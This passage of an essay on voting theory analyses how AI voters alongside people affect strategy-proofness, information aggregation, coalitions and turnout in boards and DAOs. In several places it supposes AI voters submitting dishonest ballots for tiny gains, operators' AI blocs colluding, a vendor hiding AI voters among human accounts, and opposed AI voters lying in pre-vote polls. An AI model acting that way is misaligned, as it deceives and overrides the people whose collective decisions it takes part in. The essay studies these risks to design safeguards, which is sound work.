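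Another approach assumes small mistakes. Suppose all five voters intend to vote for B, but the system records each ballot wrongly with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A voter is then decisive if the other four recorded votes split evenly, which happens with probability

$$6 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.0006$$

Voting for A is now strictly better, so the bad equilibrium disappears, but only if voters respond to a gain of less than one in a thousand. With 101 voters the same calculation gives about 6 in $10^{72}$, and it is hard to believe that any person would act on that. An AI voter could be programmed to, but the calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently. In the five-voter case, if the other four voters are copies of one model that always err together, they never split evenly, and the fifth again has no reason to switch.

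Meir, Lev and Rosenschein propose a more realistic kind of uncertainty. Voters see a rough poll, consider all results close to it and avoid any ballot that is dominated within that range, without calculating probabilities. In the example with 45, 40 and 15 supporters, a supporter of c who thinks that a and b might be tied, and that c has no chance, votes for b. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein prove that such equilibria exist under plurality rule. Voters who start with honest votes and then revise them reach one quickly, and in simulations the winners were generally better than under honest voting. This seems the most plausible of the refinements for a mixed electorate, because it needs only a poll and a simple rule of thumb. However, relying on a poll gives whoever publishes it a way to influence the result.

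### Three or more options

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority rule between two options has this property. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule doesn't use chance, lets voters hold any ranking and allows at least three options to win, it is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice. The theorem depends only on rankings and ballots, so it also applies to AI voters.

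Gibbard's 1977 theorem limits strategy-proof random rules to lotteries over one-voter rules and two-option rules. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), only lotteries over dictators, such as the random ballot, remain if the rule must also never choose an option when everyone prefers another.

Gibbard's definition of a successful lie is broad, however. Suppose a voter ranks A first, B second and C last, and a false ballot would replace a certain win for B with a coin toss between A and C. The voter gains only if they value B at less than the average of A and C. Gibbard counts the lie as a manipulation because some voter with that ranking would gain. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count only lies that benefit every voter with the same ranking. Under this weaker standard, they construct random rules with attractive properties,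 such as always electing an option that beats every other head to head. The standard suits an AI delegate that knows only its member's ranking, because the delegate cannot tell whether the member would gain from the coin toss. It offers less protection if the member has told the delegate how much they value each option.

A voter may be unable to find a profitable lie even when one exists. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) reviews research on two obstacles, which are the computing needed to find the lie and the need for information about other votes. It notes that simple search methods may work well even where the worst case is hard. Other theorems also suggest that the computing obstacle is low. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule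 is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. According to *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), when preferences are random, this probability shrinks at most polynomially as the number of voters and options grows, so a program can find a profitable lie by trial and error. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) extends this work to rules that favour some options over others, such as the many rules that favour the status quo.

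On a small board choosing among five options, a program that knows the other ballots can test all 120 possible rankings to see whether any gets a better result than an honest vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a test for AI voters. The model receives a true ranking, the voting rule and the ballots of four other voters, and may be told to vote honestly, to win, to respect civic duty or to reason as an expert. In half of the 600 elections, the voter can gain by submitting a dishonest ballot. A voter that picks ballots at random finds such a ballot in 22% of those elections, and one that tests every ranking always finds one. The paper reports results only for simple programmed voters like these, not for language models, so it cannot show whether AI voters vote dishonestly.

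Lack of information is the more serious obstacle. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks received only summaries of the other ballots, such as the number of first choices for each option. They learned to exploit the Borda rule, which awards points by rank. They had little success against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, although a voter with full information could have profited under that rule too. Minimax and Split Cycle, which compare options head to head, were the most resistant rules across the electorates tested.

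Secret ballots therefore matter more with three or more options than in a yes-or-no vote. An AI voter that waits until most votes on a public blockchain are in has nearly the full information the networks lacked.

### When a lie gains almost nothing

In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (2011), Birrell and Pass accept that voters can gain by lying and try to make the gain tiny. They call a rule ε-strategy-proof if no voter can gain more than ε by lying, whatever the other ballots are. Limiting each ballot's influence achieves this by the same argument as before, because a ballot that can barely change the outcome probabilities can barely improve the outcome for its voter. Among rules that don't use randomness, only dictatorships are ε-strategy-proof, so Birrell and Pass add randomness to an ordinary rule. For each option, they count how many ballots would have to change for it to win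 under the original rule. The new rule draws the winner at random, and an option's probability falls steadily as this count rises, until it reaches zero. One ballot changes each count by at most one, so it shifts the probabilities only slightly.

In a large election, this makes almost no difference to the result. With 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, the winner is always an option that could have won if 12,500 ballots had been different, so an option with a lead too large for that many changes to overturn is certain to win. In the assembly of 100, the method is nearly useless. With three options and ε = 0.005, Birrell and Pass can guarantee only that a variant of the rule picks the wrong winner at most 67% of the time, which is no better than choosing one of the three options at random.

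Birrell and Pass show that there is a limit to how small a cleverer rule can make ε. With $n$ voters and $k$ options, any rule with ε below $1/(nk^3)$ is one of the lotteries that Gibbard described. For 100 voters and three options, the threshold is 1 in 2,700. In the proof, they mix the rule with occasional draws that pick a voter at random and then choose an option from that voter's ranking, favoring higher-ranked options. A voter who lies loses at least ε in those draws, which cancels any gain under the original rule. Honesty is then exactly optimal under the mixed rule, so Gibbard's theorem applies to that rule.

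Most voters in a large electorate have little influence. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, prove that the number of votes that shift the outcome probability by more than a given amount has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. Simple majority rule maximizes the number of such votes.

Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, give a short proof for independent voters who are equally likely to vote either way. Code each vote and the outcome as +1 or −1, and take $k$ voters who each shift the chance of passing by more than $a$. The covariance between each of their votes and the outcome is more than $a$, so the covariance between the sum of their votes and the outcome is more than $ka$. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$, and the outcome's is at most 1. A covariance can't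 exceed the product of the standard deviations, so $ka < \sqrt{k}$, which gives

$$k < \frac{1}{a^2}$$

Fewer than 400 voters can therefore each shift the chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points, whether there are 1,000 voters or a million.

Gradwohl and colleagues show that a similar limit on the number of influential voters holds when every pair of votes is independent. It fails if everyone votes alike, because each voter's choice then perfectly predicts the outcome. If many AI voters run on one model, the designer therefore can't rely on the limit without counting them as one party.

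### Whether small gains tempt an AI voter

Birrell and Pass justify their approach by how people behave. A person may not bother to lie for a tiny gain, because lying feels wrong, the calculation takes effort and the benefit is uncertain. None of these reasons clearly applies to an AI voter whose operator has told it to get the best possible result. For such a voter, whether an approximate guarantee is good enough depends on the stakes. If the best outcome is worth $10 million more to the operator than the worst, an ε of 0.001 allows a gain of up to $10,000 per vote, which probably exceeds the cost of searching for the best ballot. If the difference is $1,000, the gain is at most $1. The operator can also reuse the software in later votes, which lowers the cost per vote.

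A rule that leaves each voter almost no reason to lie can still produce a very different result if many voters lie for small gains. In the example with 100 million voters, one ballot shifts the outcome probabilities by at most 0.0005, but 1,000 AI voters who lie can together shift them by as much as 0.5.

Groups weaken the guarantee further. Birrell and Pass show that a group's maximum total gain grows with the square of its size, because each extra member adds influence and shares in the benefit. To keep the total gain of any 20 voters below 0.001 in the same election, the rule would have to allow winners up to about 4.8 million ballots short, instead of 12,500. A designer should therefore calculate ε for the largest party rather than for a single account.

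A small ε also gives voters little reason to be honest. A voter who can gain at most 0.001 by lying can also lose at most 0.001, so a software fault or a small side payment could easily outweigh the incentive. An exactly strategy-proof rule is safer for AI voters that pursue every small gain. In practice, this means offering two options per decision wherever possible, though whoever picks the options then gains influence over the agenda. With two options, pursuing every small gain helps because it leads the AI voter to vote sincerely.

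### A model that includes an AI voter

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to *Propose or Vote* by Gersbach because the paper restricts voters' preferences. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point on a line. All ideal points are different, and everyone knows them. An AI voter makes the number of participants odd. Members who propose give up their vote, and a sole proposal takes effect without a vote. Members who are indifferent between proposing and voting choose to vote, and voters never cast weakly dominated ballots.

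Gersbach proves that the only equilibrium has the median member proposing and all the others voting. If there are several proposals, the one closest to the median voter wins. Those whose proposals lose would do at least as well by voting, so they withdraw, leaving one proposer. If that proposer is to the left of the median member, the member just to the right of the median can propose the median's ideal point, win and be better off. Such a challenge can succeed against any proposer except the median member.

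The first step assumes that indifferent members vote, though Gersbach suggests that a small cost of proposing could replace this assumption. It also holds the other proposals fixed when one member withdraws. If members could see who else was proposing before they wrote their proposals, other equilibria could exist. With ideal points at −1, 0 and 1, the members at −1 and 1 might both propose 0, because each would fear leaving the other as sole proposer. The result would be the same, but two members would propose instead of one.

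The AI voter, whose ideal point is drawn at random, always votes in Gersbach's description of the procedure, but in the proof it votes only to break ties. In equilibrium there is only one proposal, so it doesn't vote at all. It affects the outcome only through how it would vote if someone departed from the equilibrium.

Even this small part causes a problem that the proof does not cover. Suppose the members are at −4, −3, 3 and 4, as in the example, and the draw places the AI voter at 0, making it the median. If the member at 3 is the sole proposer and proposes 3, the member at −3 can propose −2 and win with the votes of the AI voter and the member at −4. The same kind of challenge defeats every other sole proposer, so the claimed equilibrium doesn't exist. If the line runs from −4 to 4 and every point is equally likely, the AI voter has a three-in-four chance of landing between the two middle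 members.

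## Stable outcomes when AI voters know more than human voters

In Gersbach's model, all voters know what they want. But many votes depend on a fact that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a software update is safe. Voters who want the same outcome may then disagree because each has seen different evidence. Game theorists call a voter's private evidence a signal. An AI voter that can test the whole update may get a far more accurate signal than a human voter who has read only a summary.

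### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a large group can find the right answer by voting even if its members are often wrong. Suppose one of two options is right, and each voter receives an independent signal that is correct with the same probability, above one half. If all voters follow their signals, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

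The theorem applies to any voters, human or AI, that meet its demanding conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence. For example, voters who all consult the same reliable source become more accurate, but they are also all wrong whenever the source is wrong. The theorem also requires a right answer, so it covers whether an update is safe but not a dispute over who deserves the treasury's money.

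### Voting against one's own signal

Condorcet assumed that all voters follow their signals, which is called informative voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that this need not be a Nash equilibrium, even among voters with the same goal, because a vote matters only when the other votes tie, and a tie is evidence about the right answer.

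*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a community that must accept or reject a restrictive COVID-19 policy. Everyone wants the policy if the risk is high and opposes it if the risk is low. Voters receive signals that exaggerate the risk. If the risk is high, 90% of voters receive a High signal, but if it is low, 60% do.

Suppose there are 11 voters, and both levels of risk are equally likely beforehand. A voter who receives a High signal and considers nothing else puts the chance of high risk at 60% and would accept the policy. But this vote changes the result only if the other ten split evenly, which under informative voting means that five of them received Low signals. Low signals are rare when the risk is high, so the odds in favour of low risk, including the voter's own High signal, are

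$$\left(\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.9\times0.1}\right)^5\times\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 90$$

to one. The voter does better by rejecting the policy. Informative voting would also serve a larger community badly, because most voters receive High signals whatever the risk is, so the policy would nearly always pass.

When voters share a goal, the combination of strategies that serves it best is a Nash equilibrium, as Andrew McLennan proved in 1998. No voter can gain by departing from it, because everyone receives the same payoff and that payoff is already as high as it can be. No group can gain either, so it is also a strong equilibrium. The result holds for people and AI systems voting together as long as they want the same thing.

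The voters still have to find this equilibrium. In the COVID-19 example with 1,000 voters, 300 could always vote to reject while the other 700 follow their signals. The policy would then get about 630 votes if the risk is high and 420 if it is low, so the right option would win either way. But somebody has to choose which 300 always reject. Han and colleagues prove that many such votes have no equilibrium in which all voters with the same preferences follow the same rule without randomising. An operator with many AI voters can assign the roles, but a thousand strangers would find it much harder to agree on them.

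High quotas also give voters a reason to ignore their signals, even if the signals are unbiased. Suppose a proposal needs 60 of 100 votes and each signal is 80% accurate. A voter is decisive only when exactly 59 of the other 99 vote in favour. If those 99 all follow their signals, they have 19 more favourable signals than unfavourable ones, so the proposal is almost certainly good. Even a voter with an unfavourable signal should therefore vote for it. However, when the proposal is good, the chance of being decisive is only about two in a million, so few people would bother to stop following their signals. AI voters that pursue every tiny gain might do so, and if all voters voted in favour regardless of their signals, the result would contain no information about whether the proposal is good.

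Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, show that large groups of strategic voters can still reach the right decision under a higher quota, provided the quota is a fixed fraction of the votes and the signals meet a mild condition. Under unanimity, however, the outcome depends on the few voters with the most unfavourable signals, so a large group gets it right only if individual signals can be almost conclusive. A quota of 60% therefore limits AI voters while harming the quality of decisions less than a veto for every voter would.

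### The swing voter's curse

Suppose a board of five people and five AI systems votes on whether to install a software update. Everyone wants to install it only if it is safe. The AI systems have tested it and know whether it is safe, while the people know only that nine in ten such updates are unsafe. The option with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

If all five people follow their beliefs, they vote against the update. An unsafe update then loses by ten votes to none, but a safe one ties and has an even chance of passing. One person's vote matters only when the update is safe, so each person has a reason to vote for it despite being 90% sure that it is unsafe. But if all five reason this way, unsafe updates tie instead. The best solution is for all five to abstain and let the AI systems decide, since they are always right.

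Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, use a similar example, also with a 90% prior belief, for human voters who differ in what they know. They assume that the number of informed voters is uncertain but at least one. If all the uninformed voters abstain, one of them could change the outcome only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only by voting for the wrong option and creating a tie. Abstaining is therefore strictly better, even though voting is free. They also prove a general version, in which an uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two options always prefers to abstain. Bahar Leventoglu discovered an error in the published proof, and Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct one in a comment with the same title.

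If only the AI voters are informed, they can decide the outcome with very few votes. One voter among 101 is decisive with probability 0.08 if the others flip coins, but with probability 1 if all the others abstain. In a numerical example from Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 36% of the electorate always votes for one side and 28% always votes for the other. The remaining 36% want whichever option is right, and a tenth of them know which it is. In equilibrium, about 24% of the electorate abstains, and the informed 3.6% settle the outcome by a margin of about 5% of the votes cast. AI voters could have the same influence under a limit of τ = 0.05 on the AI share.

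Whether people can defer in this way depends on how the rule treats abstentions. If a proposal needs 51 of 100 possible votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Requiring a separate human majority also prevents AI voters from passing a proposal when all the people abstain. Both rules protect people from AI voters with bad aims, but they make it harder for people to benefit from AI voters that know more and share their aims.

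Some evidence suggests that people respond to the swing voter's curse. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports an experiment that varied the share of partisans and the participants' prior beliefs. Participants adjusted their votes in the predicted direction, though not fully, and turnout and margins of victory closely matched the theory. Feddersen and Pesendorfer cite the 1994 Illinois elections, where 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million on a constitutional amendment. The amendment came first on the ballot, so fatigue does not explain the gap. But many voters may not have cared about it, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Neither source involves AI voters, and people may not trust a machine's knowledge as readily as another person's.

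Few real voters know nothing at all. According to *Aggregating Information by Voting*, many voters should still abstain even when expertise varies continuously and everyone has at least some evidence. A voter with weak evidence does more harm by cancelling a better-informed vote than good by adding a little information.

This advice can be wrong if the AI voters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 80 people is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and each of 20 AI systems is right 90% of the time. The table gives the chance that the majority of votes cast is right, with ties decided by a coin toss.

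| Who votes | AI systems err independently | AI systems always err together |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 AI systems | Over 99.999% | 90% |
| All 100 voters | 99.97% | 93% |
| The 80 people | 96% | 96% |

The people should abstain if the AI systems err independently, but they do best by voting without the AI systems if those always err together, even though each person is much less accurate than the AI. The correlations that Kohli and Begin and colleagues measured lie between these extremes. A designer should therefore compare the group accuracy of the AI voters with that of the people before encouraging anyone to defer.

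### AI voters with their own aims

Deferring to the AI voters is also risky if their goals may differ from the people's. Suppose one operator controls all the AI votes on the board and, with probability $r$, profits from every installation and so would vote for unsafe updates too. If the people vote against every update, the vote ties whenever the AI voters are in favour. The board then rejects half of the safe updates, or 5% of all updates, and installs an unsafe one with probability $0.45r$. If the people abstain, the board accepts every safe update but installs an unsafe one with probability $0.9r$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, abstaining is better only when $r$ is below about 11%. If installing an unsafe update is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, $r$ has to be below about 1%.

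People can do better if they know how many votes have been captured. Suppose 100 voters include 80 uninformed people, ten AI voters that know whether the update is safe and share the people's goal, and ten that belong to the vendor and always vote to install. In the large-electorate equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, each uninformed person votes against the update with probability one eighth and otherwise abstains. These roughly ten votes cancel the vendor's ten, so the informed AI voters decide the outcome. If the vendor had more votes than there were uninformed people, those people would all vote against the update, even if they believed it was probably safe.

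This outcome requires everyone to know roughly how many votes each side has. A vendor that hid half of its AI voters among the human accounts would face only half the opposition it should. Disclosing who runs each AI voter therefore helps people decide when to vote, even when it does not change anyone's voting weight.

### How large an opposed coalition can be

A vendor that always wants the same result is predictable. The problem is harder if some voters want the opposite of what the majority wants, whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose members of a DAO pay fees to AI operators, and the DAO votes on a new fee formula whose effect is uncertain. Members want the formula only if it lowers their fees, and operators want it only if it raises them.

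*Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) analyses majority-rule votes in which two groups want opposite outcomes. The majority group makes up a fraction α > 1/2 of the voters. Each voter receives an independent signal about the facts. The "informed majority decision" is the option that the majority group would choose if everyone knew the truth.

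Han and colleagues extend the k-strong equilibrium to voters with private information, and *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) applies their notion to several kinds of games. In such an equilibrium, no group of at most $k$ voters can agree, before seeing their signals, on new strategies that make at least one member better off by more than ε and none worse off. Let $\xi = k/n$ be the largest group as a fraction of all $n$ voters. Han and colleagues find a threshold $\xi^*(\alpha)$ below which there are equilibria where nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy and, as the electorate grows, ε shrinks to zero and the probability of reaching the informed majority decision approaches 1. If ξ is at or above the threshold, no such equilibria exist.

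When every signal is correct with the same probability $p$, whatever the facts are, the threshold is

$$\xi^*(\alpha)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(2p-1)\left(\alpha-\frac12\right)}{1-p} & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{1+p}\le\alpha\le\dfrac{1}{2p}\\[2ex]\dfrac{(2p-1)\,\alpha}{2} & \text{if } \dfrac12<\alpha<\dfrac{1}{1+p}\end{cases}$$

*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) had already proved that if α exceeds $1/(2p)$, a good equilibrium exists even when coalitions can be of any size. It also shows that when the two groups are close to equal in size and coalitions are unlimited, no mechanism, majority rule or otherwise, can guarantee the informed majority decision in equilibrium.

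For signals that are 80% accurate, the threshold at α = 0.6 is 30% of the electorate. Suppose 60 members and 40 AI voters each vote in their own interest according to their own signal, and the formula would in fact lower fees. On average, 48 members receive the correct signal and vote for it. Eight AI voters receive the wrong signal, believe the formula would raise fees and also vote for it, which makes 56 votes. An AI voter who instead votes against regardless of its signal removes only 0.2 votes on average, because it would have voted in favour only 20% of the time. Reducing the total from 56 to 50 therefore takes 30 such voters. The calculation is the same if the formula would raise fees. Only the minority has a reason to change how it votes, because the majority already gets the outcome it wants.

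As α approaches one half, the threshold approaches 15%. If everyone followed their signals, a coalition of 3% could overturn a majority of 51%. The 15% figure comes from a different equilibrium, in which half of the minority always votes for the proposal and the other half always votes against it. Their votes cancel, so the members' signals determine the result, and the right option gets about 65% of the votes. A coalition then has to move 15% of the electorate to the other side. But it is hard to see why AI voters with opposed interests would vote in a way that gives the members their preferred outcome. They lose almost nothing by voting this way, because no small group can change the result, but nothing leads them to do so either. The 30% figure is therefore a better guide to what might happen than the 15% figure.

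The curve is more complicated if signals are more reliable in one state of the world than in the other. *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting* (Han, 2026) gives an example where signals are correct 70% of the time in one state and 80% in the other. With a majority above 68.75%, no coalition can upset the good equilibrium. Between 62.5% and 68.75%, the threshold stays at 31.25% because members of a smaller majority can follow their signals more closely, which makes up for the lost votes. Below 62.5%, the threshold falls, first in a straight line and then along a curve, and approaches 12.5% as the majority nears one half.

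### An AI operator as the coalition

If one operator holds all 40 of the opposed votes in the example, it can act as a coalition larger than the 30% threshold, so no good equilibrium exists. If two operators hold 20 each and cannot make a deal, a good equilibrium exists. A party cap of 20% would therefore protect the members only if the operators do not collude.

The threshold depends heavily on accuracy. The last column of the table gives the size below which a single operator with opposed aims cannot destroy the good equilibrium, if all other voters belong to the majority group.

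| Accuracy of every signal | Threshold at α = 60% | Threshold as α approaches 50% | Limit for one opposed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 5% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 13.3% | 10% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 90% | Any coalition fails | 20% | 44.4% |

The last column follows from the condition $\alpha p > 1/2$. If the people who receive correct signals make up more than half of all voters, they win even when everyone else votes against them. An operator with 20% of the votes cannot stop them if people are right more than 62.5% of the time. If people are right 60% of the time, 48 of 100 votes are sure to go the right way, and the operator can prevent the good outcome. A designer can use an estimate of human accuracy to cap each party's share of the votes, although few organisations will have a good estimate.

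The model assumes that both groups have equally accurate signals, but the AI voters gain if theirs are more accurate. Suppose the 60 members' signals are still 80% accurate, but those of the 40 opposed AI voters are 90% accurate. If everyone follows their own signal, the right option for the members gets 52 votes instead of 56, and a coalition of 20 can overturn it instead of 30. At 95% accuracy the expected vote is tied, so the AI voters need no coalition. If they know the truth, voting for their own side is their only strategy that is not weakly dominated. The 12 members with wrong signals and the 40 AI voters then defeat the other 48 members. The threshold ξ* no longer protects anyone, but the condition $\alpha p > 1/2$ still does, because it does not depend on what the opponents know.

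Independence also matters. If the 40 AI voters share one model and receive the same signal, they vote as a bloc without having agreed to. In a large electorate with these proportions, the members would lose whenever that signal was correct, which is 80% of the time. People who get their information from the same source are also less reliable as a group than the condition $\alpha p > 1/2$ assumes.

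The theorem also applies only as the electorate grows without limit. With 100 voters who all follow their 80% accurate signals, the 60 members fail to get their preferred outcome about 7% of the time because of random variation alone. If 15 of the AI voters always vote against a proposal the members would want, this rises to about 21%, even though 15 is only half the threshold. With 10,000 voters in the same proportions, both figures are practically zero. The threshold is therefore a reasonable approximation for a large DAO but a poor one for a board.

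Even below the threshold, voters may end up in a bad equilibrium. Han proves that one exists whenever coalitions are limited to half of the electorate or less. If all voters support the proposal regardless of their signals, no such coalition can defeat it, so the result does not depend on the evidence. Allowing coalitions of more than half would rule out this equilibrium, but then a good equilibrium exists only if α is large enough for it to withstand coalitions of any size. Preventing coordination therefore lets a slim majority reach a good outcome but does not guarantee one.

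### A poll before the vote

Letting voters share their evidence before they vote can help them find a good equilibrium. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues propose a procedure in which voters answer a poll, see the totals and then cast the votes that count. In the natural equilibrium, voters whose preferences depend on the facts report their signals in the poll and then vote for the option that looks best given the totals. With large electorates, every approximate strong equilibrium of this procedure leads to the informed majority decision. The model also allows for voters who always prefer one option, as long as those committed to either option are not a majority, but it excludes voters who want the opposite of what the others want.

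In the COVID-19 example, about 90% of voters would report a High signal if the risk were high and about 60% if it were low. Everyone could therefore infer from a result near 60% that the risk was low, even though most signals were High. Voters only need to know how the signals are biased. They don't have to calculate what a tie would imply or decide which 300 voters should ignore their signals.

Han and colleagues also ran the two procedures with AI agents as voters. When the signals were biased, agents using a reasoning model reached the informed majority decision more often with the poll than without it. Some agents updated their beliefs after the poll and switched their votes, and according to Han they did so without an explicit hint. The experiments did not mix these agents with people.

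AI voters with opposed aims might lie in the poll. If 20% of respondents lie in the COVID-19 example, they can lower the share of High reports to 72% when the risk is high, or raise it to 68% when the risk is low. A cut-off at 70% still separates the two cases, and it would fail only if liars made up more than about 23% of respondents. For signals that are 80% accurate in both situations, the limit is 37.5%, the same as for one opposed operator in the table.

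A poll also makes it easier to require a separate human majority while still using AI expertise. AI voters can report what they found, and people can use the reports without giving up their votes. People who trust the AI systems can follow them, but a human majority can still stop the proposal if it doubts the operator's aims.

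## When voting costs effort or money

A human majority can stop a bad proposal only if enough people vote, and voting takes effort. Voters have to notice the proposal, read it and form a view, and on some blockchains they also have to pay a transaction fee. An AI voter can do the same work in seconds. Xia and colleagues expect this difference in effort between people and AI voters, and it can be enough to defeat a cap on the AI share.

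### Who takes the trouble to vote

In the 1980s Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed turnout as a game. In its simplest form, a voter takes part if

$$pB > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of being decisive, $B$ is the voter's stake (how much the better outcome is worth to them) and $c$ is the cost of voting. With 100 other voters who are evenly divided, $p$ is about 0.08. Someone who values the time needed to read the proposal at $50 will then vote only if their stake is above about $630. With 400 evenly divided others, $p$ falls to 0.04 and the stake has to be twice as large. If the 300 additional voters are AI systems with almost no costs, they keep voting however small $p$ becomes, while people with moderate stakes drop out.

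Each person who drops out raises $p$ a little for the rest, so turnout settles at an equilibrium. Suppose 400 people each have a stake of $1,000, and their costs of voting are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If $m$ others vote by flipping fair coins, the chance of being decisive is about $0.4/\sqrt{m}$. (This is half the earlier figure, which assumed everyone knew that the number of other voters was even.) In equilibrium, 137 people vote. Each has a 0.034 chance of being decisive, so voting is worth $34, and 34% of the people have costs below that. The table shows what happens when AI voters with no voting costs join these people.

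| Who may vote | People who vote | AI share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people | 137 | 0% |
| 400 people and 100 independent AI voters | 110 | 48% |
| 400 people and 300 independent AI voters | 82 | 79% |
| 400 people and a bloc of 100 AI voters | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

The 100 independent AI voters hold 20% of all votes but cast nearly half of the votes counted. If they instead vote as a bloc, almost no people vote, because one person's vote is decisive only if the other human votes exactly cancel the bloc's 100, which practically never happens when people are evenly divided.

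If all 400 people oppose what the bloc wants, there are two very different equilibria. In one, exactly 100 of them vote, and the proposal ties and fails. Each of the 100 is decisive, so each has good reason to vote despite the effort or expense. In the other, all 400 stay home, because one person voting alone can't stop the bloc. To reach the first equilibrium, the people would need some way to agree on who votes.

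In Palfrey and Rosenthal's 1985 model, when voters are unsure of one another's costs and preferences, almost nobody with a positive cost votes in a very large electorate. Real elections contradict this because millions of people vote out of duty or habit, so the model is probably better at predicting how turnout changes than how high it is. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites evidence from DAOs that fits the model. Turnout was lower when transaction fees were higher, and members with more tokens voted more regularly. But fees also rise when a blockchain is busy, so the lower turnout may have other causes.

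### What low turnout does to a cap

Estimates of DAO turnout differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Slaying the Dragon* contrasts the 6.3% average that Cong and colleagues found with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) reports that in the median DAO, 4.16% of members had ever cast a vote or made a proposal, with higher rates in smaller DAOs. But *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain, an average of 64% of voting power was used, although participation was typically lower on critical proposals.

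If AI voters hold a share τ of all voting weight and always vote, while a fraction $t$ of the human weight votes, the AI share of the votes cast is

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau+(1-\tau)t}$$

With τ = 0.2 and $t$ = 0.063, people cast about 5 of their 80 votes and AI voters cast all 20 of theirs, which is about 80% of the votes cast. The AI voters still meet the condition of Xia and colleagues, but they can pass any proposal they agree on, even if every person who votes opposes it.

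| Human turnout | AI share of votes cast if τ = 20% | τ that keeps AI voters to 20% of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16% | 86% | 1.0% |
| 6.3% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 64% | 28% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 16% |

The quotas calculated earlier also stop working, because they require an AI share of at most one third. If the quota applies to votes cast, a 20% cap no longer ensures that the AI share stays within that limit once human turnout falls below one half.

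Low turnout does less harm if people abstain because they trust better-informed AI voters that share their aims, as in the swing voter's curse. But turnout figures don't show whether people abstained for this reason or because they had no time to read the proposal.

### Capping the votes cast, or requiring a human quorum

The simplest remedy is to apply the cap to votes cast. The AI voters' combined weight is then at most $\tau H/(1-\tau)$, where $H$ now includes only the people who voted. If people cast 5 votes and τ is 0.2, the AI voters together get at most 1.25 votes. The software can calculate this limit only after voting closes, so AI voters don't know in advance how much their votes will count.

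Capping the AI voters' share of the votes cast also encourages people to vote. In the example with 400 people and a bloc of 100 AI voters, about 49 people would vote under a 20% cap, instead of almost none. The cap prevents the bloc from outvoting everyone else, but the bloc would still have about 12 votes. If the 49 people flipped coins, they would usually be so closely divided that those 12 votes would decide around 92% of outcomes.

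Low turnout can also make a human dominant. If people cast 5 votes and AI voters get 1.25, someone with only 4% of all the voting weight can cast 4 of the 6.25 votes and decide the result alone. A designer who limits each party's influence therefore has to apply that limit to the votes cast as well as to total voting weight.

A human quorum makes a vote valid only if enough people take part. Suppose at least 20 of the 80 people in the assembly must vote. If exactly 20 do, the 20 AI voters can pass a proposal by 21 votes to 19 with the support of only one person, so a quorum protects people only when combined with a cap on votes cast or a separate human majority. A quorum can also reward opponents for not voting. If 15 people support a proposal and 8 oppose it, the 23 voters meet the quorum, but the opponents can invalidate the vote by not taking part.

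Requiring a minimum number of people in favour, such as 15, avoids this problem because voting against a proposal can then never help it pass. The minimum still has to be low enough for the expected turnout to meet it. At 6.3% turnout, only five of the 80 people would vote, and a minimum of 15 would block every proposal, including proposals to lower the minimum.

### Paying delegates to become informed

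An organisation can also pay people to vote, which gives them a reason to take part even when their votes are unlikely to change the result. A flat payment of $50 would cover the time needed to read a proposal, but people would receive the money even if they didn't read it. AI voters would also receive the payment unless the organisation could exclude them.

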